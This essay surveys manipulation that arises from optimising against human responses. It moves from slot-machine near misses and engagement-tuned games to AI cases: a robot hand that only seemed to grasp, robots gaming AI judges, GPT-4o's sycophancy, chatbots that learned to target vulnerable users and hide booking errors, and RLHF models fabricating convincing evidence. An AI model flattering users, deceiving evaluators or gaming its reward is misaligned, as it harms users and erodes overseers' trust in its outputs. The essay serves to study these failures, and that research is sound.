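Machines that look identical can also have different odds. For *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, Harrigan and Dixon used freedom-of-information requests to get the design documents of four games approved in Ontario. One of them, Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, came in versions that paid back between 85% and 96.2% of the money wagered. At $1 a spin, $10 lasts an average of 263 spins on the highest-paying version and 67 on the lowest-paying.

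### Near misses

Virtual reels also let a designer choose how often players seem to come close to winning. On one virtual reel with 72 stops, one stop put the top symbol on the payline, the row that decides the result, while five put it just above and five just below. Players saw the symbol miss by one position ten times for every time it landed, compared with twice on an ordinary reel. The industry calls this clustering. Each spin is still random, and a near miss does not help predict the next spin.

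Machines made by the company Universal used a cruder method. They first determined that the player had lost, then chose a losing display from a table that often put high-paying symbols on the payline. Harrigan (2008), in *Slot Machine Structural Characteristics*, reports that Nevada's regulators ruled this method unacceptable in 1989 but accepted near misses that virtual reels produced above and below the payline.

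The psychologist B. F. Skinner proposed in 1953 that almost hitting the jackpot makes people more likely to play again. Such near misses excite people. In 10 of the 11 studies covered by *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, they were associated with large skin conductance responses, which reflect sweating and indicate arousal. It is much less certain whether they keep people playing.

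*The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) reviews the experiments and finds problems with the best-known ones. Kassinove and Schare had people play a simulated machine with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then stopped all wins and near misses and counted how many more spins each person played. The 30% group averaged 10.3 spins, compared with 5.9 and 6.7 for the other two groups, but the counts varied so widely within each group that a few persistent players could have produced the difference. Côté and colleagues found that people played longer if near misses continued after the wins had stopped. But in the first part of that experiment, a near miss came before every win, and a win followed 75% of near misses. The players had good reason to take a near miss as a sign that a win was likely, which it never is on a real machine.

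Pisklak and colleagues then ran a test on 296 students. Each play cost 5 cents and a win paid 40 cents. After 300 plays, the program replaced all wins with near misses for some students and with less win-like losses for others. Among the 178 students who got that far, the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they kept playing. Two experiments with eight pigeons each found no significant difference either. The student test was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

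In preregistered experiments with an online slot simulator, Palmer et al. (2023) found that people started the next spin sooner and bet more after a near miss than after a complete miss. These results don't necessarily conflict with the failed replication, because Palmer et al. measured the very next spin, while Pisklak and colleagues measured how long people kept playing without winning. Near misses may make people bet faster and higher without making them play longer. In the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling*, Pisklak said that the failed replication did not make people any less vulnerable to exploitation by other means.

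### Losses disguised as wins

Modern video slot machines let people bet on many lines across the screen at once. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) describes a Lobstermania player who bets 75 credits, or $3.75, on 15 lines and gets 25 back. The player has lost $2.50, but the machine highlights the winning symbols and chimes as it counts up the 25 credits, whereas it goes quiet after an ordinary loss.

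The researchers calculated how often this happens from all 259,440,000 possible outcomes of the game:

| Lines played | Real wins | Losses disguised as wins | Ordinary losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

Someone who plays all 15 lines sees and hears a win on about a third of spins, but more than half of those "wins" pay less than the bet.

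Dixon and colleagues recruited students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year and had them play Lobstermania for two 15-minute sessions, always on 15 lines. In the 40 students with usable recordings, skin conductance responses were about as large after disguised losses as after real wins, and both were larger than after ordinary losses. Heart rate, however, slowed most after real wins. The students were playing with the researchers' money, so losing their own money might have affected them differently.

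In a later experiment, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020, *Measuring Gamblers’ Behaviour*) changed only the sound, so that a simulator played a negative sound after disguised losses instead of a positive one. Players' pauses before the next spin then became more like those after ordinary losses. This is fairly direct evidence that the celebration causes part of the mistake. The evidence for disguised losses is also more consistent than the evidence for near misses.

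Disguised losses also fit the working definition of manipulation better than near misses do. A player may enjoy the suspense of a near miss while knowing it is a loss. A disguised loss gives the player a false impression of the result, and few people would want a machine to present a $2.50 loss as a win.

### What the makers knew

A casino that keeps its highest-earning slot machines and replaces the others is running a slow search for profitable designs, even if nobody there knows why some machines earn more. Virtual reels had a trial of this kind at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, which had been running 44 machines with virtual reels for almost three months when Nevada's regulators considered them in 1983.

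The hearing transcripts quoted in Harrigan (2007) show that competitors already had a psychological explanation for the machines' success. A lawyer for the manufacturer IGT suggested that "phantom" jackpot symbols near the payline might account for it. He called the symbols false advertising, but said IGT would want to offer them too, for the competitive advantage, if the regulators allowed it. The president of Bally's Nevada distributor wrote that virtual reels visually misled the player, but that Bally would market them if there was demand.

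The lawyer's explanation may have been wrong, since he was assured that these particular machines didn't show winning symbols disproportionately often. They did offer a $2,500 jackpot to players betting nickels, which was unusual enough to attract people on its own. When one machine has both features, a casino can't tell from its takings which one attracted players. So clustering could have spread across the industry because it worked, or because it came with larger jackpots and manufacturers believed it worked.

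Designers understood disguised losses just as clearly. Dixon and colleagues quote two of them from interviews by Natasha Dow Schüll, the anthropologist who wrote *Addiction by Design* (2012). Randy Adams of Anchor Gaming described players who repeatedly put in 25 and win back 15, yet perceive themselves as winning all the time. Nathan Leland of Silicon Gaming said, "Positive reinforcement hides loss." Leland used psychological terms, but the practice is older than the theory. *Vitality structures in ‘addictive’ game design* reports Skinner's remark that gambling proprietors had long known how well such reward schedules worked. Slot machines are therefore a poor example of blind search, because people who expected to profit from the tricks could usually say how they would work.

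### Matching players to stop them quitting

Online games automatically record what players do, moment by moment. A company can search this record, called telemetry, for patterns in when people stop playing, and it doesn't need to ask why they stop. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues, most of whom worked at the game publisher Electronic Arts, used telemetry to choose players' opponents in *EOMM* (2017), short for "engagement optimized matchmaking."

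Matchmaking software usually pairs players of similar skill, on the assumption that people prefer a fair game. Data from one of the publisher's games suggested that players' recent results also mattered:

| Last three results, latest last | Players who then stopped for a week |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

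The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each waiting player's skill from past matches, and use it to predict the chance of each result against every possible opponent.
2. Predict the chance that each player will quit after a win, a loss or a draw. The model that does this uses the player's last ten matches, the time between them and how often the player has played recently.
3. For each possible pair, add the two players' chances of quitting after each result, weighted by how likely the result is.
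4. Choose the set of pairs with the lowest total for everyone waiting.

Suppose Ana has lost her last two matches and Ben has won his last two. Based on the figures in the table, their risks of quitting add up to about 7.6 percentage points if Ana wins and 8.8 if Ben wins. The software would therefore favor matching Ben with someone on a losing streak who is good enough to beat him. The calculation doesn't refer to pride or frustration. The model that predicts quitting is an implicit but narrow model of people.

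Chen and colleagues also work out when fair matches are best. If c is the chance of quitting after a result, and players' histories don't matter, then pairing equals minimizes quitting when

c(win) + c(loss) > 2 × c(draw)

and maximizes it when the inequality is reversed. The argument assumes that equal players draw more often. In the publisher's own data, about 20% of matches were draws whatever the difference in skill, so without players' histories every pairing would produce the same total. Any advantage in this game has to come from treating players differently according to how they have been doing.

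The researchers trained the model on 36.9 million matches between 1.68 million players, then tested the method on simulated players. They drew groups of 100 to 500, paired the players, and counted how many would play again within eight hours, repeating this 10,000 times for each group size. In groups of 500, the new method kept an average of 261.2 players, compared with 259.2 for skill-based matching. Skill-based matching did better in groups of 100, but across the four larger group sizes the new method's advantage averaged about 0.7%.

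Chen and colleagues calculate that the gain would grow to 15% over 20 rounds if it compounded every time. Even the 0.7% is probably optimistic, because the simulation used the same model to choose the matches and to decide who quit. The model's estimate of each simulated player's chance of leaving was therefore always right. With real players it would make mistakes, and some people who stop after three losses may have been tired before they lost. Chen and colleagues report no test on live players, but they note that a company could replace quitting with another objective, including spending.

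Mobile Dev Memo's *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right* describes a field experiment with a different kind of matchmaking in a successful mobile game. Software matched the new players most likely to be active with the most active teams. These players played 12% more rounds, and revenue per new user rose by 3%. Less active teams became even less active, which a company would miss if it looked only at the new players.

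### Easier puzzles and higher spending

The results of the best public experiment on tuning a game to its players contradicted the company that ran it. *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) analysed data from a free-to-play puzzle game similar to *Candy Crush Saga*, in which players can buy extras that make a level easier. Every 20 levels from level 40 onwards, players reach a "gate", where they have to wait five days or pay about $1 to continue.

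The company believed that harder levels made people spend more, and the telemetry seemed to support this. Across the first 100 levels, a level's difficulty had a correlation of 0.55 with the likelihood that players spent money on it. But harder levels also caused more players to leave.

The experiment covered about 330,000 players who had passed level 20 and then played fewer than 20 rounds in a week. The company randomly assigned about 42% of them to a system that adjusted the difficulty every midnight, and kept the rest at the normal difficulty. The system made puzzles easier the less someone had played in the past week. For the least active players, it made pieces of the same colour twice as likely to appear together.

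| On the first day | Normal difficulty | Adjusted difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Players who returned the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Rounds in which the player used an extra | 2.3% | 2.0% |

People with easier puzzles bought less help per round, as the company would have expected. But they were more likely to pay to get through a gate when they reached one, and over 30 days they played about ten more rounds each and spent more money in total. Ascarza and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at $0.07 or $0.08 per player, a rough figure based partly on industry averages. About four-fifths of it came from purchases and the rest from advertising. Among people who had already spent money before level 20, the increase was more than twice as large.

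The experiment found something that the designers' theory had missed, but it wasn't a blind search. People wrote the rule that made puzzles easier for inactive players, and the company tested that one system against no adjustment. Ascarza and colleagues suggest that making progress motivates people to pay for more of it, but the company could have kept the system without accepting that explanation.

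It also took a lot of players. By a standard calculation, a test with about 4,600 people per group would usually detect the rise in next-day returns. Detecting the first-day rise in purchases would take more than 100,000 people in all, because so few players ever pay.

It is debatable whether the adjustment is manipulative. Many players would welcome an easier puzzle after a frustrating week. But the game changed the odds without interrupting play, so someone who paid at a gate after a run of wins may have thought they had improved. The experiment measured spending and play, which would not show whether people later regretted the purchase.

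### Patents and loot boxes

In 2015, Activision, the publisher of *Call of Duty*, applied for a patent on matchmaking that would encourage players to make purchases. The system would pair a novice with an expert who uses a desirable item, so that the novice wants to buy it. After the purchase, it might put the buyer in matches where the item is especially effective, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Activision patent matchmaking system pushing microtransactions*. The US patent office granted the patent on 17 October 2017.

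This plan starts from an explicit theory that people envy and imitate better players, while the Electronic Arts method starts from a record of who quit. The patent contains no evidence that the theory works. Activision told Kotaku that a research team working independently of its game studios had filed the exploratory patent. Game Informer's *Activision patent encourages microtransaction spending through matchmaking* (2017) reports that the company also said it had not implemented the system in any game.

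*Unfair play*, by King, Delfabbro and colleagues, examined 13 patents for selling items inside games, including this one. Some described systems that use records of a player's behaviour to adjust offers or prices. The researchers caution that patents show what companies can do, and that companies often avoid patenting a method to keep it secret. They also cite an anonymous producer of free games who said in 2015 that staff searched the telemetry for very active players and designed items for them individually. For example, staff found a player's favourite sports team on Facebook and offered the player items in the team's colours. If that account is accurate, staff used telemetry to choose whom to target, but worked out for themselves what would tempt each player.

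A loot box is a purchase whose contents the game picks at random, so it resembles a slot machine more closely than most in-game sales do. By the time King and colleagues wrote in 2019, regulators and politicians in Belgium and the Netherlands had recommended treating some loot boxes as gambling. In the United States, courts had mostly rejected claims that in-game purchases were gambling, and a senator had proposed banning loot boxes in games aimed at children. China had required developers to publish the odds of getting particular items.

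In 1983, Nevada approved virtual reels for slot machines without requiring that players be told the odds. One of the regulators who approved them argued that labels would take away the mystery and excitement. Published odds would correct the false impression that a virtual reel gives of the chance of winning. They would be much less useful in the puzzle game, where a player's chance of winning could change every midnight depending on how much they had played that week.

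## The simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp

Slot-machine designers could usually explain their tricks and expected to profit from them. In a 2017 robotics experiment, the developers wanted a simulated hand to pick up objects and had nothing to gain from a hand that only seemed to. Training still produced a hand that only seemed to pick them up, because people judged it from video in which it looked successful.

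### Learning a reward from comparisons

Some tasks are easy to judge but hard to turn into a score. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe a method for such tasks, developed at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind. It runs three processes at the same time:

1. The policy, which is the part of the system that chooses actions, controls the robot. Reinforcement learning adjusts it to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
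2. The software cuts pairs of clips from the robot's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person picks the better clip in each pair, calls a tie or clicks "can't tell".
3. The software fits a reward model to the choices collected so far, and the policy goes on training with the updated predictions.

The reward model gives a number to each moment of a clip, based on what the system observes and does at that moment. Adding these numbers up over clip A gives its total, R(A). The chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

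P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

where exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The exponential turns each total into a positive number, and dividing by the sum makes the two clips' probabilities add up to 1. Only the gap between the totals matters. Equal totals give 50%, and a wider gap gives the better clip a higher chance. Chess ratings work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

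Fitting the reward model means adjusting it until the formula gives high probabilities to the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. The software discards "can't tell" answers.

### What OpenAI reported

The paper tests the method on Atari video games and on simulated robots that hop, walk or swim, but not on grasping. The only first-hand account of the hand is in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same research. It warns that the method can produce policies that trick the evaluators, and gives the example of a robot that was supposed to grasp items but instead blocked the camera's view of them with its manipulator, so that it only appeared to be holding them. The developers then added thick white lines to the scene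 to help evaluators judge depth.

OpenAI's account consists of two sentences and an animation. OpenAI doesn't report how many comparisons the evaluators had made when the trick appeared, although it does report in the same post that teaching a robot to backflip took about 900. It also doesn't report how often the trick fooled people, who noticed it, or whether the hand learned to grasp properly once the lines were added.

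*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) credits the example to the paper, which doesn't contain it. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) adds that the robot never touched the ball, which the original post doesn't mention. There is little reason to doubt that the trick happened, since the developers were reporting a failure of their own method. But one anecdote can't show how common such failures are.

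### A reward for a grasp that never happened

Suppose evaluators compare a clip in which the hand blocks their view of the object with one in which it visibly misses, and prefer the blocked view 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so under the formula the gap between the two totals is ln 4, or about 1.39, where ln is the natural logarithm, which reverses exp. With the 10% allowance for random answers, the gap rises to ln 5, or about 1.61. The robot grasps nothing in either clip, but the formula has no term for whether a grasp succeeded.

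If evaluators also can't tell the blocked view from a real grasp, they will split evenly between those two clips. The reward model will then score them equally, so the policy will get as much reward for hovering as for grasping. Hovering is presumably much easier to find by trial and error, because the hand only has to be in the right place, while a grasp also requires the fingers to close correctly around the object.

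The policy needed no theory of mind, meaning no representation of what the evaluators saw or believed. It received only a score, and hovering scored well because it looked like grasping from the camera's angle. Park and colleagues likewise attribute the deception to the structure of the training environment, not to any awareness of the evaluator. The trick fits the working definition of manipulation because the evaluators would surely have objected if they had seen the hand from the side. It is also a clearer example of discovery by search than the headlines or the slot machines, because apparently nobody had thought of it beforehand.

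More feedback of the same kind would not have helped. It does help with a different failure, which *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) describes in the video game Pong. When people stopped giving feedback early in training, the reward model overestimated the value of unfamiliar situations, and the policy ended up hitting the ball back and forth instead of winning points. Further comparisons can correct such estimates, because a person watching Pong can see that nobody is scoring. But people who watch the hand through the same camera will keep approving of it, and each new comparison will reinforce the reward model's mistake.

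### The reward model as a model of the evaluator

Although the policy contained no model of people, the system included one, the reward model, which Christiano and colleagues call a "preference-predictor". The designers also wrote in two assumptions about people by hand, the choice formula and the 10% error rate. Both are about how consistently people choose rather than how they see.

In the paper's robot tasks, the reward model was a small network with two layers of 64 units. It predicted people's choices from the robot's own observations and actions, not from the clips people watched. If the grasping experiment used a similar network, the reward model may have learned only that people preferred certain hand positions. It wouldn't have needed to represent the camera or the evaluators' mistake.

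Even such a limited model makes a large difference to the search. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems in the paper did, and the reward model scored the rest. This let the policy practise on predicted approval far more than any person would have had the patience to watch. The hand example shows that a policy can find a trick without having its own model of people, but not that the search would have worked without such a model anywhere in the system.

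### Evaluators who see only part of what happens

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) work out what this kind of training does when evaluators can't see everything. Each course of events has a true value to the evaluator and an apparent value, which is the evaluator's estimate based on what they can see. Training on the evaluator's choices maximizes the apparent value. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, and the underestimation error is the amount by which it falls short.

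The paper defines two failures by comparing the trained policy with the policy that has the highest true value:

- Deceptive inflation: the trained policy causes more overestimation on average and has a higher apparent value.
- Overjustification: the trained policy causes less underestimation on average but has a lower true value, because it gives up some real performance to make its work look good.

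In an invented example, a firm grasp is worth 10 points and an empty hand 0. Reaching from the side gives evaluators a clear view but works only 7 times in 10, so its true and apparent values both average 7 points. Hovering in front of the object is worth 0, but an evaluator who is 80% sure that the hand is holding something values it at 8. Training therefore favours hovering. This is deceptive inflation because overestimation rises from 0 to 8 and apparent value rises from 7 to 8.

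Suppose the robot can also grasp from the front, which always works but hides the object. The evaluator is only 30% sure that a hidden object is in the hand, so the front grasp is worth 10 but appears to be worth 3, and training favours the side grasp. Switching from the front grasp to the side grasp reduces underestimation from 7 to 0 but also reduces true value from 10 to 7, which is overjustification.

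Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of the two failures must occur whenever the policy that looks best is not truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof rests on an identity:

apparent value − true value = overestimation − underestimation

with every term averaged over what the policy does. Moving from the truly best policy to the one that looks best raises the apparent value and lowers the true one, so the left side grows. The right side can grow only if overestimation rises, underestimation falls, or both.

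The theorem assumes that the same events always look the same to the evaluator, and that the evaluator's choices follow the preference formula, applied to the values they expect given what they see. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and a training process that finds the policy with the highest apparent value. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that real people don't choose this way, but expect real problems to be at least as bad. The theorem describes the policy a perfect search would find, so it can't show how many trials a real robot would need to find it.

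The definitions don't depend on what the system knows. Scott Emmons, who co-wrote the paper, told Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that the team deliberately chose a definition that covers deception learned by trial and error. His example of deceptive inflation is a child who is told to clean the house and sweeps the dirt under the couch. In his example of overjustification, the child carries the broom through the living room while the parents are trying to watch television, to make sure they see it.

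### Correcting for what the evaluator believed

One possible remedy is to work out what the evaluators thought they saw. Lang and Forré (2025) illustrate this with the robot hand in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. If the developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can treat the evaluator's approval as approval of grasping, and then reward real grasps.

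In the invented example, the evaluator gives a hidden hand 8 points and is 80% sure that it holds the object. If g is the value of a grasp and h the value of an empty hand, then

8 = 0.8g + 0.2h

This equation alone has many solutions, including g = 10 with h = 0 and g = 8 with h = 8. In the second solution, an empty hand is worth as much as a grasp. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the ambiguity, and show that it can persist even with unlimited comparisons and a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs. Here, a clear side view would resolve this ambiguity by showing that the evaluator values a grasp at 10, provided a grasp is worth the same from every angle.

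Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four small simulations of an assistant installing software, where the evaluator sees only a log and the assistant can hide error messages. Ordinary training never found the best policy. The corrected version found it in three cases, once by luck. The simulated evaluator's beliefs were known exactly, but a real person's would not be. The correction also requires a more detailed model of the human than the reward model that caused the problem.

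An evaluator who knew how the robot behaves could make the correction mentally. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) shows that a person who knows an assistant's policy can still form well-calibrated beliefs when the assistant blocks their view. The person becomes less certain but not systematically wrong. The people who compared clips of the hand presumably didn't know the robot's policy, which kept changing during training.

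### The white lines and later repairs

The white lines were a sensible fix because they gave the evaluators information they lacked. But they fixed only one problem, and only after someone had noticed it. Leike and colleagues present people's ability to spot and correct undesired behaviour during training as a strength of the method, yet evaluators could not reliably spot the hovering hand from their viewpoint. The lines also didn't change what the search rewarded, so any other pose that looked like a grasp would still have earned a reward.

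AI models, instead of people, now often watch video of robots in training and judge their progress. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained robots on 40 tasks, starting from random behaviour and using the judge's estimate of progress as the only reward. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were the judges, most failures happened because robots found behaviour that looked like progress but didn't complete the task. The judges misread objects that were partly out of view and gave credit to robots that had only come close to the goal. Since AI judges make similar mistakes to people, the simulated hand's apparent grasp probably depended more on missing visual information than on anything peculiar to human minds.

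Schroeder and colleagues also trained their own judge, partly on videos of failed attempts. Robots reached at least 50% success on 24 tasks with this judge, compared with 7 when GPT-5 was the judge and 5 when Gemini was. The robots could still exploit the new judge's errors, but did so less.

Such exploits are easy to miss because a robot can get better at the real task at the same time. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers, using a reward model that scores video frames. The success rate rose from 17.2% to about 27%, but the share of attempts that opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14.1% to 25%. When the arm was trained on the simulator's record of whether the right drawer was open, success rose at least as much and wrong-drawer attempts barely changed. On a physical robot, the policies trained with the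 reward model opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% before that training.

This happens because training favours whatever scores better than the behaviour it replaces. Most early attempts achieved almost nothing and scored very low, so opening either drawer was an improvement. If training doubled the weight of both outcomes relative to the other failures, success would rise from about 17% to 26% and wrong-drawer attempts from 14% to 21%.

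This rule lets developers check for trouble before training by comparing the scores of a suspected failure with those of the attempts it would replace. Luo and colleagues report that its predictions held in all nine studies where they tried it. They also repaired the reward by redrawing each video so that every object the instruction didn't name stayed in its starting position. Opening the wrong drawer then no longer looked like progress. Success rose by 14.1 percentage points, with no clear increase in wrong-drawer attempts.

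Unlike the white lines, developers can put this repair in place before training starts, but they still have to know what kind of mistake to look for. Redrawing the other objects would not have exposed the hovering hand, because the hand could appear to grasp without moving any of them.

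## Chatbots trained on users' ratings

The simulated robot hand began training with no information about people. A chatbot's language model has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including flattery, sales talk and lies, so it can't show what a search would find without a model of people. But the score in its later training can be as crude as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Comparing the model before and after that training shows what it learned from the ratings beyond what it had learned from text.

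### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. By 27 April the company had decided to withdraw it. The model had become sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

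OpenAI trains its chatbots by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. Some measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes this signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

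A small change in the weight given to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be enough to make a chatbot more flattering. Suppose a frank answer scores 8 on the main training signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 30% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 7.1 to 6.9. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8, and training makes flattery more likely.

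Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy in its models, but the launch process didn't test for it. The company relied on the users' response and launched the model. In its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

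*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a fuller account of the decision, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, but OpenAI released it because of its metrics. After the release, one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

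Users' approval therefore served as a training signal and also counted in the test that picked HH. An A/B test that measures how pleased users are is a poor check on a model that has learned to please them.

It's less certain how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a comparison with the same update trained without those ratings. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked, which supports OpenAI's account. The ratings brought out a fault that designers already knew about. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI's own rules already required its models to avoid it.

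According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI rolled the model back to a version from March that was also sycophantic, because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding. They found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, although such cases can't show which part of the training contributed, if any did. In August OpenAI replaced the model with the less validating GPT-5, which some users found cold. In October the head of ChatGPT circulated a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says it pays attention to return visits because they show that ChatGPT is useful.

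### Simulated users with a weakness

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) compares a chatbot before and after training on simulated users' ratings, a comparison missing from the GPT-4o episode. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave the chatbot's responses a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what had earned approval, then repeated the process with the new version.

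They set up four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different starting points in all:

| Situation | What earned approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user feels tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Encouragement | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| A booking tool fails where the user can't see it | Not hearing about an error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
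| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant first experience | To leave out the drawbacks |
| A user asks about a political issue | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The original model rarely behaved badly, but it already gave some bad advice and tended to agree with users about politics. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the training method only sampled answers at random from the current model and reinforced the ones that users liked.

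The researchers had created the weakness by telling the simulated users what to reward. They acknowledge that the advice setting is unrealistic, and that most people who confide in a chatbot wouldn't reward it for encouraging a drug habit. So in the first setting they made only some users vulnerable, and described those users to the chatbot as gullible or dependent on it. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result held when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

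The model's knowledge from text makes the largest difference here. A headline test picks one winner for all readers, so a trick that works on 2% of them and annoys the rest will lose. A language model can use the trick only in conversations where it detects signs of vulnerability. The original model had no incentive to do this until it was trained on users' ratings.

Williams and colleagues tried two main safeguards. They first mixed ordinary safety-training data into each round of training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total, but it improved scores on standard safety tests. They then had another language model remove harmful conversations before training. This screening often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot only switched from lying about bookings to discouraging people from travelling, which the screening model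 was worse at recognizing. In the settings about temptation and politics, the screening model caught most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned the behaviour from borderline cases that got through.

The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, any difference disappeared, presumably because nothing in the test questions resembled those users.

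No real people took part in these experiments. Deploying such a chatbot and retraining it on the responses of people in distress would be hard to justify. The results therefore show that this kind of training can find and target a weakness in a small group, but they don't show how common such weaknesses are among ChatGPT's users.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did test real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write short programs. They then hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether a model had produced an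 output before or after the training.

The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's general preferences between chatbots, and the other on judgements of similar arguments. They scored the programs by whether the code passed the two simplest tests in a larger set, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check code with a few simple tests.

| Task and training score | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
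|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Both versions of the question-answering model made up evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more believable and its arguments more consistent. In one case it fabricated economic statistics, and a judge wrote that the statistics showed the answer was right. The trained programming model wrote code that was hard to follow, so the judges relied on their own simple tests, which faulty programs often passed. They spent slightly longer on these programs than on those written before training and still made more mistakes.

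Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the output was correct. Those models improved at the tasks, and their wrong answers misled people much less often. This suggests that the flawed score, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the misleading answers.

Other researchers, one of whom had also worked on the experiments with simulated users, later inspected the code and argued that the flaws were worse than any competent developer would accept. The software had cut the passages so short that in about 88% of training cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward only arguments that sounded good. The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but used a newer language model, gave both models the full passage and asked for the reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49%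 to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. The missing text therefore can't explain the whole difference.

The original team replied that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. They also said that cutting long inputs is common, and that they never instructed a model to deceive people or rewarded one for doing so.

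The critics make the stronger case about ordinary training. If developers can fix the problem by showing the reward model the text, the experiment provides little evidence about how often careful companies produce misleading chatbots. But the critics didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the programming model, where they found milder faults. The experiment is still good evidence of what happens when the score can't measure real success, as with the robot hand. The persuasive habits learned in training also worked on human judges who, unlike the reward model, had the passage in front of them.

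### What a rating leaves out

A rating records which answer someone preferred but not why, so training on ratings can amplify something nobody wanted, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show in *Alignment Tampering*. They prepared a language model so that, for certain requests, it gave either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor answer that didn't. Another model, GPT-4.1, ranked the answers by how helpful and harmless they were. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 usually preferred the one that didn't mention "AI".

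The good answers still ranked higher, and they contained the word "AI". After reinforcement learning on these rankings, the share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100%. People who ranked a sample of the answers showed much the same pattern as GPT-4.1, so the effect doesn't depend on using an AI judge.

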